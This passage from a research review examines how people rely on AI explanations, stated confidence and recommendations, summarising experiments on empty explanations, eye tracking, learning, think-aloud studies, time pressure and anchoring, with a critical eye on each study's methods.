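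*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in an experiment with chess puzzles. Useful explanations led to better test scores than empty ones, but satisfaction did not differ measurably between the three groups. In both experiments, people knew they would soon have to solve problems alone, so they had a stronger reason to read the explanations than most users of AI advice do.

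A bad explanation can also make people trust an AI less than they would with no explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, and found that fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues ran an image-classification experiment in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), and found that people who saw weak explanations that made little human sense underestimated the system's accuracy. So people do notice some kinds of bad explanation, and they needn't read closely to do so, because an explanation that looks senseless at a glance is itself a cue to distrust the advice.

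In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) also used an empty-text control, in an energy-forecasting task. They concluded that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. But their judges were language models, so the result is not evidence about people.

### Real explanations and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested real explanations with 1,626 people. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the logic questions.

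On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlights explaining that answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. But on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases. In signal-detection terms, this looks more like a lower threshold for accepting advice than better discrimination. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a one-point gain in accuracy on those is enough to cancel a five-point loss on the other eight in the overall score.

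For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone got these particular reviews right, so the AI's mistakes were easy to see. Participants also learned after every review whether they had answered correctly, so they may have caught the AI making obvious errors early and trusted it less afterwards.

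The other two tasks compared an explanation with no explanation and did not include an empty one, so they can't establish whether people respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every answer that lacked one, including wrong answers. Someone who read such an argument carefully and found it convincing would also accept more wrong advice.

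In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked more directly whether explanations lead people to abandon right answers. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's verdict. About half also saw how strongly each feature of the car had pushed the AI's estimate up or down. The researchers altered the AI's input data so that it was wrong half the time, and they gave participants no feedback.

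Over the twelve tasks, people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice once on average, and replaced a wrong answer with right advice 0.6 times. Explanations made little difference. The correlation between seeing them and abandoning right answers was 0.105, or about 0.3 extra abandoned answers per person, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200.

The paper's argument that explanations do harm depends on a longer chain. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. People who rated it as more transparent tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning more right answers. With those attitudes held constant, higher transparency ratings were associated with abandoning fewer. Only the first link, from explanations to transparency ratings, is experimental. The researchers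 assigned the explanations at random and counted the abandoned answers directly, but they measured transparency, competence and responsibility with a questionnaire after the tasks. Participants who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent afterwards to make sense of having done so.

Overall, people who found the AI transparent switched to its answer slightly more often, and the increase was almost exactly the same whether the answer was right or wrong. This again looks more like a greater willingness to accept the AI's answers than worse judgment. The researchers interpret their results through dual-process theory, but they did not measure how anyone processed the explanations.

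### The belief that machines are accurate and unbiased

People may treat the label "AI" as a cue before they see any explanation. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people use a *machine heuristic*, a rule of thumb that whatever a machine produces must be accurate, objective and free of human bias. In a 2019 experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, 160 people booked a flight through an online agent that appeared to be either a person or a machine. Participants were more willing to give their credit-card details to the machine. Those who already believed strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy disclosed more to the machine than other participants did, but no more to the human agent. This is good evidence that the belief affects behaviour, though people relied on it to judge privacy, not whether answers were correct.

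In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people in the US to rate ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), then showed them an AI's verdict and let them change their rating. One group saw only the verdicts, half of which were wrong by design, and more than half of the people in this group still moved towards the verdict. Other participants also read either a plausible argument by ChatGPT or a poor one, which might mention cats when the statement was about humans. The type of advice affected how often people accepted it, but this effect was often smaller than the effect of receiving any suggestion.

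This shows how far a verdict can move people without any explanation. People also move towards advice from other people, and Sergeeva and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the machine heuristic. Even the bare verdict came with the words "based on the data collected by the system", which implied evidence that nobody could see.

Two experiments that compared humans with machines cast doubt on whether the photocopier result applies to AI. According to a review of earlier work by Shymanski and colleagues, Bingjie Liu found in 2021 that empty explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. A later experiment on comment moderation found that empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but had no such effect for AI moderators. People may accept empty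 reasons from other people out of a courtesy they don't extend to software.

### Stated confidence

Confidence can describe a whole system or a single answer. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied confidence in a whole system. They varied a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people then observed in use. They measured trust by asking about it and by counting how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on what people observed. A single figure for the whole system can make a clerk more or less willing to accept its advice, but the clerk can't use it to work out which recommendation to doubt.

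In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how the certainty expressed in an explanation affects people's judgment of an answer. People read a language model's answers to questions, each with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. The researchers then varied how certain the explanations sounded. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence (the probability the model assigned to its answer), people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

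People can tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones without checking any facts if they trust confident wording and distrust hesitant wording, as long as the wording accurately reflects how likely each answer is to be right. Better discrimination is therefore no proof of analytic processing. A system can also explain why it is uncertain, which gives the reader something to think about. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, some participants who read about the sources of the AI's uncertainty said they used them to "judge when to trust the system less".

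### Length and style

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Participants estimated the chance that an answer was correct rather than deciding whether to act on it, so the result concerns trust more directly than reliance.

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 factual claims were true and how sure they were. Participants could then ask for advice, which came in one of eight handwritten styles. These included stating the key evidence directly, reasoning step by step, only asking probing questions, and including deliberate absurdities. Every style raised confidence, but accuracy did not always improve. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points,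 while probing questions brought no measurable improvement. The style people liked best, which surrounded the evidence with plausible but tangential detail, had no statistically significant effect on accuracy either.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of style and content very well. Each style came with its own five claims, so some of the differences may be due to the claims, and several styles left out or distorted the evidence as well as rewording it. The advice with absurdities in it raised accuracy by about 18 points, but 26 of the 40 claims were false. Advice that makes people suspicious of everything will push them towards answering "false", which raises their score on this set of claims even if they are no better at telling true from false. Sabouri and colleagues make this point and treat the study as exploratory.

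### When a cue is a good guide

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik distinguished between how well a cue indicates what people want to know and how heavily people rely on it. Most of the experiments above measure how heavily people rely on a cue. Whether that reliance is a mistake depends on how well the cue indicates what they want to know, which varies from one system to the next.

The AI's confidence scores in the study by Bansal and colleagues were a good guide to its accuracy. It judged 24 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was most confident correctly, and 18 of the other 25. Suppose someone accepted every high-confidence answer without reading the review and judged the rest alone, getting 82 per cent of them right, as unaided people did overall. Their score would be 89 per cent, the same as participants achieved with the AI's answers and confidence. This estimate is a little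 generous, because low-confidence reviews may be harder for people too, but it shows how much a person can gain from a cue alone.

The scores were this useful only because the researchers had corrected them. The model's raw confidence did not match its accuracy well, which is common in neural networks, so they adjusted it using reviews with known answers. Without that adjustment, the percentage on the screen would have looked just as precise but been a less reliable guide to the model's accuracy.

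Length works in a similar way. If the clerk's system adds a line for every piece of evidence against an applicant, a longer explanation means more evidence, and the clerk has some reason to take it more seriously. The connection disappears if the bank tells a language model to write five sentences about every application, and it could reverse if the model writes more when the case is weak. The explanations would look alike on the screen, so the clerk could not tell which kind of system had produced them.

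People can learn how far to trust a cue if they find out whether the advice was right, as participants did after every item in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The clerk usually doesn't. The bank's records will eventually show which approved applicants defaulted, but an applicant the bank turns down never has the chance to repay. A clerk could accept confident rejections for years, many of them wrong, without seeing evidence that the percentage was a poor guide.

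## Whether people read the explanation at all

A person's final answer seldom shows whether they read the explanation, so some researchers also observe what people do before answering. They time people, log their clicks, track their eyes, test what they have learned or ask them to think aloud.

### Time, and an instruction hidden in the text

The easiest measure to record is how long people take after an explanation appears. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analyzed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants saw a table of grades, family background and debts, gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion and answered again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation. The others saw which facts had most influenced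 the AI's suggestion, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text.

In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of people did not follow it, although they had all passed an ordinary attention check. This figure probably exaggerates how little people read in general, because the instruction came with the easiest student in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so nobody had much reason to read on. Some people may also have read the instruction and ignored it.

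Throughout the experiment, people settled on a final answer faster when the AI agreed with them, taking 54 per cent as long as when it disagreed. Spending longer on disagreements is sensible, but it means that people give the least attention to cases in which they and the AI have made the same mistake.

A long time is harder to interpret than a short one. Nobody can read a paragraph in one second, but someone who takes twenty seconds may have been rereading the student's grades or been distracted. Long explanations also take longer to read. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text, although all three gave the same information.

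The extra time did not bring better judgment. Final answers that people gave within two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took more than twenty seconds. Harder cases presumably take longer, so this doesn't mean that thinking did harm. But people spent the most time on the text explanation, and those with no experience of AI who saw it could barely tell good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 76.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. People with experience of AI did somewhat better with the same text, switching 51.1 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer over their decisions and, if anything, followed wrong advice more often.

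### Clicks to open an explanation

Some systems show an explanation only when the user asks for it, so researchers can tell from the logs who never saw it. According to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, researchers log clicks on explanations, which types people open and how long they spend on them.

In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), 32 pathologists, trainees and medical students searched 48 tumour images for dividing cells. An AI drew a box around each cell it judged likely to be dividing. Right-clicking on a box opened a card with a heat map, a confidence level, a chart of possible cell types and ten similar examples. Three participants hardly used the AI. The other 29 opened the card for an average of 14.5 per cent of the AI's recommendations. Fourteen of them never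 opened one, and only four opened more than half. They kept a card open for 4.3 seconds on average, which is hardly long enough to compare ten examples. They did want the AI's advice, though, since they turned on its boxes at least once in 99 per cent of the images.

An unopened card is very good evidence that someone did not read an explanation, but it doesn't show why. Many of these participants may have thought it quicker to look at the cell itself, and the click may have put some of them off. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), a tutoring system showed some users the first page of an explanation automatically and let others choose whether to open it. Eye tracking showed that the first group paid about as much attention to the page as those who chose to open it. It seems that some people who wouldn't click on an explanation will still look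 at one that is already on the screen.

### Where people look

Eye trackers let researchers measure attention to an explanation separately from attention to the advice beside it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave eye-tracking glasses to 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated hospital room. The doctors examined a mannequin, read its chart and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, with four explanations at once, and could revise their own doses. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

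The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The average explanation received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few doctors. For the blood-pressure drug, the doctors' final doses were much further from the AI's when its advice was unsafe. They prescribe this drug in their work, so they may have recognised a dangerous dose without needing an explanation.

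Nagendran and colleagues also used the weight-of-advice formula to calculate how far each doctor moved towards the AI's dose. They found no strong relationship between this shift and how much the doctors looked at the explanations. The doctors also did not look more at the explanations they later rated as more useful, so asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor way to find out whether they read it. The experiment had only 19 doctors, so it could have missed modest relationships in both cases.

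An explanation can also change how much people look at the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training to judge whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI was wrong on six of the 24 X-rays. Half the participants could open a card with guidance on where to look in the image and what to look for, but no diagnosis.

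When the AI was wrong, people with access to the card moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for people without it. They looked at the X-ray for 5.12 seconds, against 4.26, and rejected 56.5 per cent of the wrong advice, against 51.2 per cent. That is about nine more rejections out of 168, and Han and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. They analyzed eye movements and final answers separately, so it isn't clear whether the people who looked back most were the ones who caught the errors. They also warn that looking back and forth often can be a sign of uncertainty or a demanding screen.

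Explanations drew attention away from the evidence in a test of software for planning nurses' shifts. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, asked 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants, to accept or decline six suggested changes to a shift plan. The staff did this once with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without. With reasons on the screen, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent, while the share spent on the plan itself fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent. The staff accepted about four and a half of the six suggestions either way.

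Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons made it less necessary to check the plan. But people may simply have checked it less, which would be a problem if the advice were wrong. The experiment can't show which is right because the researchers did not score the suggestions as right or wrong. The two kinds of explanation also served different purposes, since the X-ray card showed people what to check, whereas people could use the reasons for shift changes instead of checking.

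The position of a flaw may also affect whether people notice it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that people reading a chatbot's answer pay more attention to the early part than to the rest. If people read written rationales the same way, they will be more likely to miss a false statement in the last sentence than in the first.

### What people remember and learn

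An experimenter could also take the explanation away and ask people what it said. Anyone who can repeat a specific detail must have taken it in, but people may also read an explanation, use it and then forget it. Gilbert and colleagues tested memory, but not for AI explanations. Recall also doesn't show that people weighed the explanation, since a clerk can remember "two late payments" without checking the dates. A test of learning is more demanding because people must apply what they read to a new case.

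Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, reasoned that people who process an explanation properly should learn from it, even if they aren't trying to. In their online experiments, people saw two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Participants answered three questions on each of eight facts, with different meals every time. The first question was a pre-test, the second came with some form of help, and the third was a post-test.

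Every participant received three kinds of help, each for different facts. For some facts, they learned only whether their answer was right. For others, they also read a one-line explanation after answering. For the rest, an AI called the Meal Assistant helped them, and they did not learn whether their answer was right. The researchers wrote the AI's output themselves and made it always correct, but they warned participants that it could be wrong.

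The experiments differed in what help the AI gave and when. In the first, with 251 people, it gave a recommendation and an explanation along with the question. In the second, with 268 people, it gave both only after the person had made a first choice. In the third, with 221 people, it gave only an explanation, for example that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and people had to work out which meal this favoured. The idea for the third came from navigation research, in which people learned more about a route if the map showed their position but didn't tell them when to turn.

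Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as a share of the improvement that was still possible after the pre-test:

learning = (post-test − pre-test) / (1 − pre-test)

Someone who rises from 50 to 70 per cent has gained 20 of the 50 available points, which gives 0.4. If the score falls, the formula divides the change by the pre-test score instead. The table shows the average for each kind of help.

| Experiment | What the AI showed | Learning with the AI | Learning when told only right or wrong | Learning from an explanation after answering |
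|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 2 | The same, after a first choice | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 3 | Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three versions of the AI helped people answer better while its help was on screen. But when the AI recommended an answer, people learned no more than if they had only been told whether they were right. When it gave just the explanation, they learned about as much as from an explanation shown after they answered.

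The explanations were good enough to learn from, because people did learn from the same kind of explanation when it came after their answer. People given a recommendation most likely followed it without thinking much about the explanation beside it. They couldn't do that in the third experiment, because the AI's help was useless unless they read it and compared it with the meals.

This is some of the best evidence that people often process explanations superficially, but it has weaknesses. Gajos and Mamykina never tested the recommendation and the explanation-only version in the same experiment. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, and most in the third were paid. That probably didn't cause the difference, because a repeat of the third experiment with only volunteers supported the same conclusions. The screen also differed, with green arrows pointing to the recommended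 meal in the first two experiments and to the explanation in the third.

People who learned nothing may still have read the explanation. Someone might read that avocados are fatty, see that this fits the recommendation and forget it a minute later. Because the Meal Assistant never made a mistake, the experiments also can't show whether people who process an explanation are better at catching errors.

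In the second experiment, the researchers expected people to learn more if they first committed to an answer, but they didn't. Earlier work had found that this procedure reduces overreliance. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may do so by making people think harder about what they already know, without making them combine it with what the AI tells them. If so, people could reject more wrong advice without reading explanations any more closely.

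Removing the recommendation helped some people more than others. With only the explanation, people with a high need for cognition had an average learning score of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for people with a low need. The two groups did not differ measurably with the other two kinds of help.

### What people say while deciding

Thinking aloud can reveal what people make of an explanation, which a timer or eye tracker can't do. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recorded 26 people thinking aloud as they used AI advice. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI that was wrong on six of them. For eight cases, the explanation showed how much each feature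 or word had counted in the AI's prediction. For the other eight, it showed two similar people, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

Chen and colleagues use "intuition" for any belief or rule of thumb that people bring to a decision. They found that three kinds led people to overrule the AI. One was a strong intuition about the answer. For example, a participant who knew that lorry drivers can earn good money ignored a prediction that contradicted this. When a strong intuition agreed with the AI, people decided quickly and sometimes didn't check the explanation. People with weak intuitions studied the explanation more closely, but usually accepted the advice if they found nothing clearly wrong.

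People also had intuitions about features (which facts should matter and how much) and used them to look for faults in the explanation. One participant noticed that the AI had picked out the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and took this as a sign that the person's main profession wasn't professor. Finally, people had intuitions about the AI's limits, for example that it does badly on unusual cases or can't be trusted on a case if it got similar ones wrong.

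| Task | Alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The table shows how often people were right. The AI alone was right on 62.5 per cent of these cases, so people who saw similar cases did better with the AI than either did alone. The sample was small, and Chen and colleagues advise paying more attention to the trends than to the significance tests.

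The similar cases helped partly because they exposed the AI's mistakes. Whenever the AI had been wrong about both of them, it was also wrong about the case at hand. People could see these earlier errors at a glance and use them as a reliable cue. But several people also compared the cases carefully and found clues in the biographies that they had missed before.

Feature weights helped people less in overruling the AI. One participant described being led to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading the biography. In 18 decisions with feature weights, people gave up a correct answer they had reached alone to follow wrong advice. In eight of these they said their own intuition was weak, in six they found the explanation convincing, and in four they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway. In another six decisions, the AI agreed with the correct answer people had reached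 alone, but they switched to a wrong one, mostly because they objected to some detail of the explanation.

These people had thought about the explanations, at least to some extent, so their mistakes count against the idea that overreliance is only a failure to read. We can't tell from the experiment how much the explanations contributed, because the AI's advice always came with one. Most participants had considerable experience with machine learning, and talking through a decision probably makes people more attentive than usual. Their remarks may also be rationalisations, like those in Wason and Evans's reasoning experiment.

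### Looking, understanding and deciding

People can look at an explanation and still misunderstand it. In another part of the nurse-scheduling study, the same staff used forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many colleagues would be absent. A shaded band around the forecast showed its uncertainty, and an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. When Rollwagen and colleagues asked which days called for a change to the plan, people scored at least 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many could not interpret the bands, which they had to look at to say which days were the most or least uncertain. Scores on those questions were between 0.28 and 0.50.

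People's average confidence in their decisions still fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale when the bands were added. Dual-process theorists would expect a display to have some effect as a cue even when people can't use its content. But a simpler possibility is that people also had to answer the difficult questions about uncertainty when the bands were on the screen, and this alone could have lowered their confidence.

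Someone who understands an explanation may have good reason not to change their decision. They may already agree with the advice, or think the AI is right but explained its reasons badly. But understanding an explanation doesn't always help people change a decision when they should. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, the examples that increased reliance on wrong advice also seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

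People may also read an explanation to defend a decision they have already made. When participants in Chen and colleagues' study disagreed with the AI and saw that it had been wrong about both similar cases, most became surer of their own answer and came up with reasons for the AI's mistake. They were usually right to do so, but someone with a wrong answer could search for faults in the same way. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it. Eye tracking can't show whether someone is reading to check their answer or to defend it, because they may read every line in either case.

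### Reading under load

None of these researchers varied time pressure or gave people a second task while measuring how they processed explanations. Rollwagen and colleagues tried to keep distractions out of the room. Han and colleagues varied how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, but not how busy people were. The doctors in the simulated hospital room had a demanding job, but it was equally demanding whether the advice was safe or unsafe.

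*Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* suggests that participants seldom opened the cards because pathologists work under time pressure. This is plausible, and participants spent only about 29 seconds on each image. But the study had no slower group for comparison, so they may just as well have skipped the cards because they found them unhelpful.

Eye tracking and learning tests would be better ways to fill this gap than asking people to think aloud, which adds to mental load, as Nagendran and colleagues point out. For example, an experimenter could repeat the meal experiments while people remember a string of digits, and test whether they still learn from the explanation when there is no recommendation to follow.

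Without such experiments, it's hard to tell whether people who accept more wrong advice under load have stopped reading the explanation.

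## Time pressure when advice is shown on the screen

Researchers usually hurry people using AI advice by putting a timer on the screen. In the experiments below, the advice was a ready-made recommendation. People who consult a chatbot also decide what to ask and when to stop, so a timer may affect them differently. On the dual-process account, hurried people should follow more wrong recommendations when the advice is AI-first, but may stick to their own answers when it is AI-second.

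### Logic puzzles with a soft timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens, each with its own set of treatment rules. One alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and had a migraine and brain fog. Its rules linked brain fog to low blood pressure, and prescribed tranquillisers for low blood pressure combined with a migraine, thirst and bloating. Tranquillisers were best because they accounted for four of the five symptoms. Vitamins also fitted the rules but accounted for only three, and the other three medicines on offer were wrong. The best medicine earned one point, a second-best one half a point and a wrong one nothing.

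The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time, for an average score of 0.70. Every recommendation came with a short explanation that named the intermediate symptom, in this case low blood pressure. One group got this help AI-first, another got it AI-second, a third had no AI, and a fourth had a random mix of all three. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people ended up agreeing with.

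People had 60 seconds per puzzle, shown on a timer that turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero. The timer then counted into negative numbers, and people could keep working. Those in the AI-second group had another 20 seconds to revise their answer. A second clock counted down the time left in the session.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timer on in alternate blocks. In the AI-first condition, overreliance was 51 per cent without the timer and 56 per cent with it, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.13). In the AI-second condition, it was 37 per cent without the timer and 42 per cent with it.

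This design probably made the timer's effect look smaller than it was, because the untimed average included many answers from people who had already learned to hurry. People who began without a timer worked differently in a later untimed block, after they had worked with the timer. They then answered about as quickly as they did with the timer on. Swaroop and colleagues think that people learn a fast way of doing the puzzles and keep using it. Practice may account for some of the change, since people tend to speed up at puzzles anyway.

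In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked for a single 20-minute block, either with the timer or without it. Untimed people with AI-first advice took 76 seconds per puzzle, compared with 48 in the first experiment, which fits the idea that hurried habits had carried over.

| Help | Timer | Poor advice followed | Average score | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | Off | 41% | 0.77 | 76 |
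| AI-first | On | 59% | 0.74 | 41 |
| AI-second | Off | 36% | 0.79 | 79 |
| AI-second | On | 44% | 0.76 | 55 |
| No AI | Off | – | 0.66 | 86 |
| No AI | On | – | 0.51 | 44 |

With the timer on, AI-first overreliance rose significantly, by 18 points from 41 to 59 per cent (p = 0.008). Swaroop and colleagues describe the 8-point AI-second rise as marginal. People under time pressure also followed more poor advice when it came first than when it came second (p = 0.04). Judging by the standard errors, though, the difference between the two increases could easily arise by chance, so these results don't show that the timer increases overreliance more when advice comes first.

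The timer also didn't raise overreliance in every group. Among people who received a mix of arrangements, overreliance was 50 per cent without the timer and 44 per cent with it. Without the timer, this group followed more poor advice on their AI-first puzzles than people who had AI-first advice every time (p = 0.001). Earlier researchers had also found that people rely more on help they get only occasionally, which they called a scarcity effect. With the timer on, Swaroop and colleagues found no scarcity effect, perhaps because people who always had AI-first advice then relied on it just as heavily.

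Relying more on the AI hurt people's scores very little here. Hurried people with no AI lost 15 points, from 0.66 to 0.51, while those with AI-first advice lost three. The AI scored 0.70 by itself, so it was only slightly better than an unhurried person working alone but much better than a hurried one.

The published figures also don't show whether hurried people became worse at telling good recommendations from poor ones, because they don't include how often people followed the AI when it recommended the best medicine. The small drop in score could have occurred either because people were worse at telling them apart or because they were more willing to accept any advice.

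It is also unclear whether anyone stopped reading the explanations, because every recommendation came with one. A group given recommendations alone might have reacted to the timer in the same way, a possibility that Swaroop and colleagues leave for future work. About half the poor advice recommended a second-best medicine that did fit the rules. A person could check such a recommendation step by step and find nothing wrong with it, and would find a better medicine only by comparing it with the others. The measure of overreliance would therefore include a hurried person who checked the AI's reasoning carefully and then stopped.

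Group averages also hide large differences between people. Those who followed a lot of poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without the timer. The researchers split people into a more reliant half and a less reliant half. The less reliant half scored higher than both the AI and unaided people, even with the timer on. Under the timer, the more reliant half scored higher than unaided people but not significantly higher than the AI. Personality questionnaires given beforehand, including one on need for cognition, did not significantly predict which half someone would be in.

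### Fake reviews and a thirty-second bonus

In Haduong and Smith's study, 302 participants judged each hotel review, saw the classifier's verdict and then gave a final answer. One group saw the verdict without an explanation, while others also saw highlighted words or a rationale written on request by ChatGPT. In the timed rounds, participants had to answer within thirty seconds to earn a bonus.

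| What people saw | Relative AI reliance in timed rounds | Relative self-reliance in timed rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Little change | Fell |
| Verdict and highlighted words | Fell | Fell |
| Verdict and written rationale | Fell | Fell |

In the groups with explanations, both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance went down under time pressure, which suggests that people became worse at telling when the AI was right. If they had only become more willing to follow it, relative AI reliance would have gone up. Suppose that someone without a time limit switches to the AI's answer in 45 per cent of the disagreements in which it is right and 30 per cent of those in which it is wrong. Relative AI reliance is then 45 per cent and relative self-reliance 70 per cent. If hurrying only makes this person more willing to switch, the two switching rates might rise to 55 and 40 per cent,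 which would raise relative AI reliance to 55 per cent and lower relative self-reliance to 60 per cent. In the groups with explanations, people instead switched less often when the AI was right and more often when it was wrong, as they would if the two rates had moved to, say, 38 and 37 per cent. These invented figures exaggerate the size of the change.

In Haduong and Smith's regressions, pressure significantly lowered relative self-reliance (p < 0.001) and overall accuracy (p = 0.007), but the fall in relative AI reliance missed the usual threshold (p = 0.078). That fall is the evidence that pressure didn't simply make people more willing to follow the AI, so this conclusion is less certain than the finding that self-reliance fell. The regressions also use a single term for pressure, which covers ordinary rounds, timed rounds and rounds in which mistakes cost people part of their bonus.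 So they don't test the effect of the time limit by itself, or whether it harmed people with explanations more than people without them.

Under the time limit, self-reliance fell even among people who saw only the AI's verdict. They had no explanation to skip, so the limit must have interfered with something else, most likely their reading of the review. It presumably had the same effect, to some extent, in the other two groups.

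The written rationales give a better hint that people stopped using content. In the untimed rounds, both ratios were higher with a rationale than with the verdict alone, and time pressure removed this advantage. ChatGPT wrote the rationales to order, but they could still help because it had to base them on the review. One rationale called a review deceptive because it praised the hotel too much and mentioned no downsides. A reader with enough time can check the review for downsides and, on finding a complaint about the plumbing, see that the rationale is weak. Without time to check, the reader learns only that a reason was given. Dual-process theorists would expect the advantage to vanish under load for this reason, although the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

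Highlighting worked less well. Even without a time limit, people who saw highlighted words switched to correct advice less often than people who saw only the verdict, perhaps because the highlights didn't seem to make sense.

One participant reported looking for typos and missing punctuation in the untimed rounds, but in the timed ones "ended up relying on the AI's decision". Participants finished the timed rounds with about ten seconds to spare on average, so they could have checked more than they did. When mistakes cost money, they spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer on the advice. The extra time brought little improvement. They switched to correct advice more often when it came with highlighted words, but both ratios fell again when it came with written rationales. Most people are close to guessing when they try to spot fake reviews, and more time doesn't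 help much if they don't know what to look for.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described *anchoring*, in which people who see a number before making an estimate start from that number and adjust too little, even if it is irrelevant. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. If an AI's recommendation works as an anchor, hurried people should stop adjusting sooner and give answers closer to it.

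Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, set this out as a formula. Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will pass a course. On their model, the person's odds in favour of "pass" are:

odds = (student's record)^α × (AI's prediction)^β × (prior belief)^γ

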